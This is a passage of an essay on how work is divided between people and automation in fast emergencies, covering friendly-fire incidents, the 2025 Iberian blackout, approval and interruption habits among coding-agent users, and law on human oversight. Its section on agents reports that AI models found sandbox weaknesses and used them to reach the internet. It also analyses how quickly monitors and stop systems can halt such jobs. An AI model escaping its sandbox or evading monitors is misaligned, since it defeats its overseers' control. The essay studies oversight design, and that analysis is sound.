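The crew had a minute, longer than anyone had over Überlingen, but they had little to judge by except the classification they were supposed to check. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, and the rules for recognising this kind of missile were so broad that a descending aircraft could fit them. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The crew's training had concentrated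 on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that no battery could fire without an extra step. John Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed on 2 April. A false missile track appeared, and an officer at battalion headquarters told a battery to make its launchers ready, intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. A person had taken the last step before the launch without selecting the target.

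A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That suited the heavy missile attacks the army had designed Patriot for, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force estimated that, with up to 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate would eventually lead to a death.

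The approval rule from the previous section needs the error rate among engaged targets rather than among all observations. Patriot's radars misjudged only a handful of friendly aircraft out of millions of observations, but American batteries fired in 11 engagements, nine at ballistic missiles and two at friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong. Eleven engagements is a small sample, but a crew who had known that roughly one target in six would be friendly might have waited for the Tornado to turn.

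People make the same mistake in the other direction. During the same week, an American F-16 pilot's equipment warned that a hostile radar had locked on. The pilot fired at the radar and hit it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery, where nobody was hurt.

### Seventy-eight seconds in the Iberian grid

The electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. Voltage rose until generators disconnected automatically, whereas the problem in the earlier examples was an overloaded line. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presents the findings of 49 investigators. The Spanish government's official inquiry, *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), gives many of the times to the millisecond.

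Operators in Spain control voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when connected. They switch the coils by hand, one at a time. Power stations can also hold the voltage down automatically.

| Time | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power began to swing back and forth across the grid, and voltage dipped | Operators connected extra lines and disconnected four reactors |
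| 12:16–12:25 | The swings returned | Operators cut exports, connected two more lines and disconnected four more reactors |
| 12:26–12:28 | Voltage was rising | Operators connected five reactors |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to climb throughout the grid | Nobody could respond in time |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected | Automatic protection |
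| 12:33:20–12:33:22 | Six stages of emergency cuts to customers | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France and Morocco were all open | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:30 | No voltage remained | |

For half an hour, the operators did work that people do well, recognising the swings, telephoning their French and Portuguese colleagues and twice damping the swings by connecting extra lines and reducing exports. But these measures also raised the voltage, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains. The operators had disconnected reactors because the voltage was low at the time. They reconnected one, at Morata, after four minutes.

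At 12:26 the operators also asked a power station to start up to help control the voltage. It was the fastest one available in the south, but it needed an hour and a half, and the grid failed seven minutes after the request.

The operators had 78 seconds between the start of the last rise in voltage and the point at which the cascade of disconnections could no longer be stopped. They had connected five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28. At that pace they might have connected about three in 78 seconds, but only if they had recognised the problem at once. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest.

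The automatic equipment was fast enough, but it made things worse because each device protected its owner's equipment and none protected the grid. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) shows that when the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on its high-voltage side was 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's limit of 435. The protective device was responding to a higher voltage on the generators' side of the transformer. Those generators had been helping to hold the grid's voltage down, so when they disconnected, it rose further and the next ones disconnected too.

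Automatic cuts to customers then worked as designed, but engineers had designed them for a shortage of power. Lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, so cutting off customers, however quickly, could not fix the original problem and may have made it worse.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that runs the Spanish grid, argues that its reactors worked correctly and that they cannot replace the continuous control that some power stations had failed to provide. ENTSO-E's investigators also found shortcomings in the power stations and did not identify a single cause, but they recommended that grid companies control reactors automatically. That seems right because the choice is simple, engineers can specify it in advance, and a wrong choice is easy to reverse.

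People were again indispensable in restoring power after the collapse. No automatic system could have followed a fixed plan through so many surprises, and operators had hours rather than seconds to act. Within eleven minutes, Spain was receiving power from France. Operators then built up separate islands of supply around hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco, added customers in steps and joined the islands together. Several attempts failed, and operators had to re-energise the affected regions from neighbouring ones. By seven the next morning they had restored 99.95 per cent of Spain's supply.

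### Safeguards and leftovers

The table puts the cases side by side.

| Case | Who selected | Who acted | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground avoidance | Computer | Computer | Too little for a pilot | 13 pilots saved by late 2024 |
| Überlingen | Computer and controller, in conflict | Pilots | 36 seconds | 71 deaths |
| 737 MAX | Computer | Computer, with pilots expected to cancel | About 4 seconds, by Boeing's assumption | 346 deaths |
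| Emergency braking | Driver, then computer | Driver, then computer | A second or two | Half as many rear-end crashes |
| Uber in Tempe | Computer, but operator in emergencies | The same | 5.6 seconds from detection | 1 death |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Computer classified, crew approved | Crew ordered the launch | About a minute | 2 deaths |
| Iberian grid, last phase | Operators for reactors, devices for disconnection | The same | 78 seconds | Blackout |

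The time available to act does not explain all these results. The Patriot crew had more time than the Tupolev crew, who had more than any driver, but both crews made fatal choices. The Patriot crew could not check the computer's classification against another source. The Tupolev crew had a second source but no clear rule for which to follow.

The Spanish operators were a safeguard while the grid was swinging and again during the restoration, because they could see the whole system, telephone people who knew more and change their plan when something failed. In the final 78 seconds, switching the reactors was a leftover task. It was the operators' job only because nobody had automated it, and no person could do it fast enough.

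The pilots of the 737 MAX were leftovers in a worse sense, because Boeing's safety case depended on them responding quickly. A company that assumes such a response in its calculations has to show that ordinary people respond that quickly with all the alarms sounding. Uber's operator is harder to classify, because an attentive person could have saved Herzberg, but the company had designed a job in which people were unlikely to stay attentive.

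The machines that took over completely and did well had narrow tasks. Pulling up to avoid the ground and braking behind a stopped car require the same few actions every time, and the computer waits until almost nothing else would help. MCAS also had a narrow task, but it could act at the wrong time based on one sensor and keep acting. The automatic protection in Spain relied on accurate local readings that did not show what the grid needed.

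### Rescues that nobody counts

All these cases come from a biased sample. Investigators spend years on a fatal crash, but a pilot who corrects the autopilot may not mention it, so the records make people look worse than they are. The records can also make machines look worse than they are, because a car that brakes in time to avoid hitting a child leaves no police report. Researchers can detect that benefit only by comparing large numbers of cars, as Cicchino did.

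In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to estimate how often people prevent accidents. Observers on routine flights had found that crews dealt with an equipment malfunction on about one flight in five. Over ten years of airline traffic, that would amount to almost 50 million flights, compared with roughly 300 accidents that investigators might blame on human error. The comparison shows how little of the crews' work appears in accident statistics, but it greatly exaggerates how many disasters they prevented, because most of those malfunctions would not have caused a crash.

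Auto GCAS is unusual because the aircraft records each activation, so engineers can count its rescues individually. Airlines could learn more about human rescues if they examined flight data from ordinary days as carefully as they examine crashes. The Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 is a strong reason to do so, because a different crew had handled the same malfunction and landed safely on its previous flight.

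The evening before the crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta by hand. After landing, they reported the incorrect speed and height readings to the engineers. They did not mention that the stall warning had been shaking the control column for most of the flight, or that they had switched off the motor. The engineers did not find the faulty sensor, and the next crew took off in the morning.

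## What is left for people when AI agents act at machine speed?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The machines that did well in emergencies had narrow jobs, like braking or pulling up, but an agent can plan, choose each step and carry it out in almost any work done on a computer, including much that Fitts and his coauthors thought only people could do. The person sets the goal, then mostly approves steps, reviews the result or deals with whatever the agent could not handle, much as Waymo's remote staff answer queries from a car.

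The division of work between people and AI agents follows the leftover pattern again. Developers automated planning, selecting and acting as soon as models could do them, and left people the checking, which Kaber and Endsley thought people did badly. But most agents write software or documents, and that work can usually be paused until a person answers, unlike the response to an overheating power line. The harder cases are those where an agent can do harm before anyone notices, or where waiting for a person would itself do harm.

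### Three settings for an agent

Users of coding agents can usually choose how often the agent must ask permission. The table matches three common settings to Endsley and Kaber's ten levels.

| Setting | Nearest level | What the person does | If the person does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before each step | 6, blended decision making | Approves the step, refuses it or suggests another | The agent waits |
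| Ask only before risky steps | 9 for routine steps, 6 for risky ones | Approves risky steps and can interrupt the rest | The agent waits at risky steps |
| Run freely | 9, supervisory control | Watches and can interrupt | The agent continues |

An agent that asks before each step fits level 6 only loosely, because at that level the person helps generate the options. When the user just clicks "yes", the agent generates all the options and the two share the selection, a combination that none of the ten levels has.

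An agent that asks permission only before risky steps changes its level of automation as it works, which makes it a form of adaptive automation. Its safety depends on how well the software recognises a risky step. A rule that requires permission to delete files may miss a command that overwrites them. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a newer arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a second agent gives the final approval when the first reaches the limits of its permissions. The person then has no part in selecting even the risky steps.

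When an agent runs freely, its level of automation depends on whether anybody is watching. If the user is away, the agent is effectively at level 10.

Large organisations will find it hard to avoid running some agents this way. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) considered what an organisation can do when it has far more work than its staff can handle. People could share the cases with the machine, write rules for it or decide cases in batches. Under each arrangement, some cases go through without a person looking at them.

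### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which people click so often that they stop paying close attention. The company found that users approved 93 per cent of the requests.

The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't show whether the approvals are any use. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 requests are harmful (an invented figure) and that the user refuses 70, which gives the same approval rate whichever 70 they refuse. The user is an excellent safeguard if those 70 include all ten harmful requests, but a user who refuses at random will stop fewer than one of the ten on average.

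Anthropic also studied how habits change with experience. New users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interruptions rose as well, from 5 per cent of turns to 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between messages from the user.)

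Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and start supervising. That change alone would make them interrupt more often, even if they had learned nothing, because someone who approves every step can simply refuse one and has less reason to interrupt. They may also have learned when to step in. People who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from beginners in other ways too.

Anthropic's engineers intervened less as the models improved, from an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3. The agent may have needed less correction, or the engineers may have looked less closely, and the number of interventions cannot show which.

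The pace of the work makes close supervision difficult. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. Someone running ten agents at that pace would get a new result every 4.5 seconds on average. The longest turns are also hard to supervise because they last so long. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and some agents now work for days.

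Approving single steps is a weak safeguard when an agent works for long periods. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The model then used the weakness to upload its work to the public website GitHub. A reviewer who saw one command at a time might have mistaken much of that hour for ordinary troubleshooting. OpenAI therefore argues that monitors have to follow the whole sequence of actions.

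### What review catches

Few controlled studies measure how many of an agent's mistakes people catch. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of finished code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into code. They found that AI models caught more of these bugs than contractors paid to review the code. Contractors who worked with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

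Models have improved a lot since then, so people reviewing code alone have probably fallen further behind. Bainbridge's objection to human monitoring applies here too. If a company uses an agent because it programs better than its staff, it can't expect much from having the same staff check the agent's code line by line. The useful finding is that people were good at dismissing false alarms.

Review also takes time. In a 2025 trial, the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools and accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the tools' suggestions. The slowdown is out of date, because agents are now far more capable. But the acceptance rate is far below the 93 per cent for Claude Code. The programmers were judging code in familiar projects, while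 Claude Code users were mostly being asked for permission to continue.

A designer could have an agent stop once, at a point where the person can judge the result without retracing the work, instead of asking for permission fifty times. Osmani notes that people who delegate whole tasks already rely on evidence such as passing tests and screenshots. This saves a lot of reading, but an agent that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in each.

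### Cyber defence

Security teams have less freedom to choose when to look. An intruder who breaks into one computer usually tries to move to others. In criminal intrusions in 2025, this took 29 minutes on average, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report. A team could stop the average intruder by hand if somebody opened the right alert promptly, but no team could stop the fastest that way.

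Opening the right alert promptly is difficult because there are so many. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite 2023 figures from Vectra AI, a company that sells security software. Teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds. They could not deal with 67 per cent of them and said that 83 per cent were false. Spending one minute on each alert would take 75 hours of work a day. If the neglected alerts were genuine as often as the rest, a team would miss about 500 genuine ones daily. Vectra has an interest in making the problem look serious, but missing even 50 a day would be worrying.

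AI software now investigates unusual activity and writes a step-by-step explanation, but an analyst still has to review it. Conklin and colleagues say these explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them. They also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning often does not match how it reached its answer. An analyst could therefore read an explanation carefully, find it sensible and still learn little about whether the conclusion is right.

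Microsoft's Defender software can already disable a user's account or cut a computer off from the network without approval when it detects an attack in progress, and analysts can reverse this afterwards. Under the approval rule, that is reasonable for an office computer, because a mistake would lose someone an hour's work, while a delay could let the intruder reach every machine in the company. It is much less reasonable for a computer that controls equipment in an operating theatre. Before an attack begins, the company should decide which machines to exempt.

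Repairs are much slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. AI can write a repair quickly, but someone still has to test it and find a time to restart the equipment. People have kept both selection and implementation here, and an attacker may need much less than a month to exploit a flaw.

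Analysts seem to want to keep the final judgement. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a working security centre, the only study they found that followed analysts using language models over time. The analysts used the models to make sense of events and gather context, but seldom to reach a verdict. The study recommended showing analysts evidence instead of recommendations.

Conklin and colleagues propose software for submarines, where a technician may have to watch a network of nearly a thousand devices while helping to track other vessels. The software would estimate how busy the crew is from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby. It would handle more low-risk alerts itself when the crew is busy, and pass more alerts to the crew when the submarine is communicating with the outside and so easier to attack.

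The idea is sensible because it treats the technician's attention as limited and variable, but it could teach a busy technician to accept whatever the software decides. Conklin and colleagues recognise this risk, and would log every alert the software handled and regularly require people to review a sample. The whole scheme depends on whether the submarine's data predict how well people review alerts, which they have not yet tested.

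### Grids, railways and air traffic

Operators of power grids, railways and airspace usually have minutes or hours to decide. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid operators calculate the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. A faster action therefore leaves more time to decide. If a line will disconnect in ten minutes and the chosen power stations need four minutes to respond, the operator must decide within six. If a switching sequence would solve the problem in twenty seconds, the operator has nine minutes and forty seconds.

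Railway staff must respond to accidents within minutes but may have a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. Air traffic supervisors can divide up the airspace one or two hours ahead, unless a colleague falls ill or the military closes an area without warning.

A European project that included grid and railway companies produced a framework for using AI in all three fields. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe three ways of dividing the work:

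- "AI-assisted full human control", in which the AI gathers and analyses information and may select a decision, but the operator carries out every action;
- "joint human-AI decision-making", in which both can observe, decide and act, and must keep each other informed;
- "full AI-based control", in which the operator directs a set of automatic functions without handling their details.

The first arrangement reserves action implementation for people, which is an odd basis for calling it full human control. An operator who carries out whatever the AI selects is in much the same position as a pilot obeying a collision-avoidance instruction.

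The operator has a larger role in the framework's working example. GridOptions, a tool already used in a grid company's control room, proposes several plans for preventing overloads during the next 24 hours and shows the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operator selects a plan and carries it out. The company loses little by waiting for that decision because it has a day to plan. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want to keep this arrangement until the tool has proved reliable, so that operators can learn how it behaves and gradually come to trust it.

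Full AI-based control has the weakness Bainbridge described. If something fails, the operator can take over control at the most detailed level under the framework, but an operator who has spent months giving broad instructions would need regular practice to do so.

Mussi and colleagues, from the same project, would give the AI the tasks that require speed and precision, and leave people the decisions that require judgement, ethics and an understanding of the situation. This is close to the compensatory principle. They add that the tasks given to a person must form a role that makes sense to that person, a condition found in neither Fitts's list nor the leftover principle. They argue that people stay committed to work when they can see why it matters and how it fits with what the machine is doing. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far human oversight of such systems is feasible.

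Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose what they call bounded autonomy, in which the person's role depends on the task.

| Person's role | What the person does | Where it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing during operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds, stopping a cascade of failures |
| On the loop | Watches and can override | Steady operation, predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
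| In the loop | Must approve each important action | Restoring service after a failure |
| In command | Sets goals, limits and the point at which people must be called | Crises and disaster recovery |

Their reasons differ from row to row. People are too slow to balance a grid within milliseconds. A person should approve the restoration of service because a mistake could cause serious harm. In a crisis, events may be unlike anything in the AI's training data, and somebody has to answer for choices such as which region loses power. Sharma and Pursiainen admit that people also judge badly under stress, so they recommend exercises and simulator training as well as human authority.

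The restoration after the Iberian blackout supports keeping people in the loop when restoring power. But the harm that automatic protection did before the restoration suggests that taking people out of the loop is safe only if the machines protect the whole grid. Sharma and Pursiainen require safeguards when people are out of the loop, and designers would have to do most of their work on those safeguards.

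The boundary between a fast failure and a crisis is harder to manage. In the last 78 seconds in Spain, people could have exercised command only through limits set beforehand. Bounded autonomy is a proposal without experimental support, and a company that adopted it would need to test whether its operators and software recognise that boundary when they reach it.

### Thirty-five seconds after the order

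AI developers also face this problem when they train agents. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the network filter around its sandbox and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until employees shut it down manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

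OpenAI already had a rule meant to limit such delays. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, the most serious alerts go to several teams at once. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good default because the teams should stop the activity when they are uncertain, but it still relies on people to act.

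In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a more reliable arrangement. The company's most capable models now train without internet access, and a central system can stop a job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, named after that system, the model's output stops within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene".

The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) says that a model under this system can produce output only if its job has permission to run. When somebody orders a stop, the system marks the job, and the next request for output fails. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, every job it covers loses permission until the system is working again.

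The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something has decided to stop the job. The full time is

time to stop = noticing + deciding + halting

If the monitors take 12 minutes to detect a problem, as they did in September, and staff use the full 30 minutes to decide, the agent runs for nearly 43 minutes, including 35 seconds for the halt. Making the halt instantaneous would shorten this by a little over 1 per cent. A faster halt would have helped more in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours trying to end the run than if they spent it working out what was happening.

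Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending a message or copying a file. The median turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds. If stopping an agent of that speed takes 35 seconds, a person has ten seconds to decide to interrupt a typical turn before it ends.

To stop an agent much sooner, OpenAI has to automate the decision as well. Its monitors can now pause a job directly when the risk is high enough, and a job stops automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet. The approval rule supports this even when most alerts are false. Suppose nine alerts in ten are false, a needless halt does 1 unit of harm in lost computing time, and failing to halt a dangerous job in time does 100. If staff had to approve every halt and prevented 90 per cent of the needless ones, they would avoid .9 × .9 × 1 = 0.81 units of harm per alert. But if they also delayed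 20 per cent of the necessary halts too long, they would add .1 × .2 × 100 = 2 units.

Too many needless halts would also be dangerous, because engineers might weaken the monitors to get their work done. Uber did something similar when false alarms kept making its test cars brake. OpenAI's staff therefore still have to investigate alerts, improve the monitors and decide which jobs may restart. After the September incident, the company decided not to resume training that model, a decision it could make without a deadline.

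## What does the law require, and who answers for the outcome?

Two important rules on human control, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, do not generally require a person to choose or approve each action. They therefore leave room for machines that respond faster than people. An organisation that lets a machine act without approval must still obey the law and answer for any harm. When the machine is wrong, the operator on duty is often the wrong person to blame.

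### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
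- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

None of these requirements is binding yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed fields such as policing, recruitment and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A company that has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model until it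 significantly changes the design.

Software that chooses remedies for an overloaded power line would probably count as high-risk, because the high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of electricity. Under the 2026 law, software meant only to improve efficiency does not perform a safety function, but a component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property.

Article 14 will not apply directly to cars or aircraft, and the 2026 law also removed machinery from its direct scope. The EU plans to add similar requirements to the separate laws on those products. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

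### Can a system faster than any person comply?

On a strict reading, a system whose decisions take effect within 50 milliseconds can't meet the oversight requirement, because the overseer must be able to override it "in any particular situation" and nobody can react that fast. The EU's data protection supervisor offers some support for this view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The supervisor concentrates on people who can intervene before a decision takes effect and warns that they need enough time to react, but states that the paper is not a legal interpretation.

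On a more lenient reading, people can oversee a system over weeks of operation without being able to stop each decision. The wording supports this in two places. The overseer may "reverse" an output, which makes sense only if some outputs take effect first. Also, when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on the identification until two competent people have confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Lawmakers required human confirmation before action in that case, but not for high-risk systems in general.

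The lenient reading is more convincing because the strict one would ban some fast safety equipment, even though the article is meant to protect safety. No court has decided the question, since the article does not apply yet.

Even so, a stop button would not be enough for grid software that could black out a hospital in one second. The company would have to restrict what the software can do beforehand, and show that operators could notice a series of bad decisions and stop it. Stopping the software must also be safe, so if it is balancing the grid when an operator switches it off, something else has to take over.

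*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives an engine's fuel-injector pump as an example of a system too fast for human oversight. Engineers control the pump by defining its limits in advance, which works because they can specify every situation in which those limits must hold. Manheim and Homewood warn that engineers cannot specify every situation if the setting changes or nothing restricts what the system may do, which is a serious problem for general AI agents.

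### "Appropriate" judgment over weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's rule is more flexible. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the U.S. government said that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander could meet the standard by deciding when and where to switch on a missile defence system, without choosing each target.

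The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before troops use it. Some defences against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from this review. (In a saturation attack, the enemy sends too many missiles at once for defenders to deal with one by one.) The exemption covers defending crewed bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, but not targeting people. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

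The exemption is reasonable for a warship under missile attack, but it relies on people to supervise a weapon when they have the least time to do so. Patriot crews were supervising their weapons in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft. Limits on where and how long a weapon may operate are probably a better safeguard, and the directive also requires them.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how a quick revision would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily introduced weapon into causing such an incident, so that allies would close their bases to American forces. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions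 instead of replacing them.

The U.S. Department of War's list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version in mid-August. The 90 days ran out in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted at the time. It is unclear whether a revised directive has followed.

### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One example was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the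 pilots' errors, although automation had helped create the conditions for them.

Elish chose a few striking cases, so they don't show how often this happens. Operators can also deserve part of the blame. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator, who had been looking at a phone, but did not charge Uber.

Elish's argument is strongest when the operator had no real chance to prevent the harm. In such cases, people often confuse role responsibility, the duty an organisation assigns to someone, with causal responsibility, how much that person's actions influence what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018) separate the two in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. A grid company can give an operator full role responsibility for every remedy while all the operator's information comes from the software that recommends the remedies.

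### How much did the operator determine?

The ResQu model measures causal responsibility with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy (*H*) of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of zero. The operator's share is the uncertainty that remains once we know everything the machine contributed, divided by the uncertainty at the start:

operator's share = *H*(outcome, given the machine's contribution) / *H*(outcome)

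Suppose the grid software recommends switching in half of all cases and waiting in the other half, and the operator follows 95 per cent of its recommendations of each kind. (These figures are invented.) Before we know the recommendation, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, so its entropy is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining entropy is

−.95 × log₂(.95) − .05 × log₂(.05) = 0.29 bits

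The operator therefore determines 29 per cent of the outcome. If a shorter deadline leads the operator to follow 99 per cent of recommendations, that share falls to 8 per cent.

Douer and Meyer used the model to analyse decisions about autonomous weapons and found that the human share is often low even when people have major functions. They concluded that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. This warning is useful to designers, who can estimate the human share before they build a system.

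The measure is less useful for assigning blame, because it does not show whether the operator's influence helped. An operator who rejected 5 per cent of recommendations at random would also score 29 per cent. The model also ignores time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. Suppose the software needs approval before it can switch, and the operator would always agree but answers too late in half the cases. The table adds this case to the other two.

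| Operator | Entropy of the outcome | Entropy once we know the recommendation | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 95% of recommendations | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 29% |
| Follows 99% of recommendations | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| Always agrees, but is too late half the time | 0.81 bits | 0.50 bits | 62% |

The slow operator gets the highest score despite adding only delay. An operator with a low score can still be to blame, since someone who had ten minutes to check a remedy and never looked would score zero. To judge blame, an investigator also has to ask what an attentive person could have done in the time available.

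### Producing a decision or correcting it

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by its causal role in a decision. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without the person, as when the person must approve it. It is corrective if the process produces a decision by default and the person can prevent or change it, as with a veto. Approval and veto are adjacent levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but Baum and Laux regard the difference between them as one of kind.

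An operator who must approve every remedy helps to cause all of them, including those approved without checking, while an operator with a veto helps to cause only the outcomes they change. The operator with a veto may still be to blame for the others. The law can also punish people for failing to act when they had a duty and a chance to do so, though someone with only two seconds to veto hardly has that chance.

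Baum and Laux argue that human oversight, in the sense of Article 14, is always corrective. A person who clicks "approve" without judging anything is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. The same person can help to run a process and oversee it, but may find it hard to view it critically. In that case, they would have someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

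Correction can take place during operation, in later reviews or through limits set beforehand. In Baum and Laux's example, emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity, and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves, still has a corrective role. This seems right, but it stretches the meaning of "oversight". Their definition requires an overseer who can monitor operations and intervene, so someone who sets a limit once and never looks again would not qualify.

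### Must a person decide because someone must answer?

Many people think a person should make any decision that could kill someone, because a machine cannot answer for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a careful version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if a weapon chooses its own targets and commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict the choice, or the commander, who could not control it, and meaningless to punish the machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

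But if this argument is right, adding a person who presses a button does not solve the problem. Someone who approves a target in two seconds, with no information except the machine's classification, has no more control than Sparrow's commander. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use the weapon, which is more consistent than keeping it and finding someone to blame.

Requiring a person to decide can also help organisations avoid responsibility. EU data protection law gives people special rights over important decisions made "solely" by machines, so a company has a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe a similar incentive in a withdrawn proposal for an EU law on AI liability, which would have excluded systems in which a person played a role.

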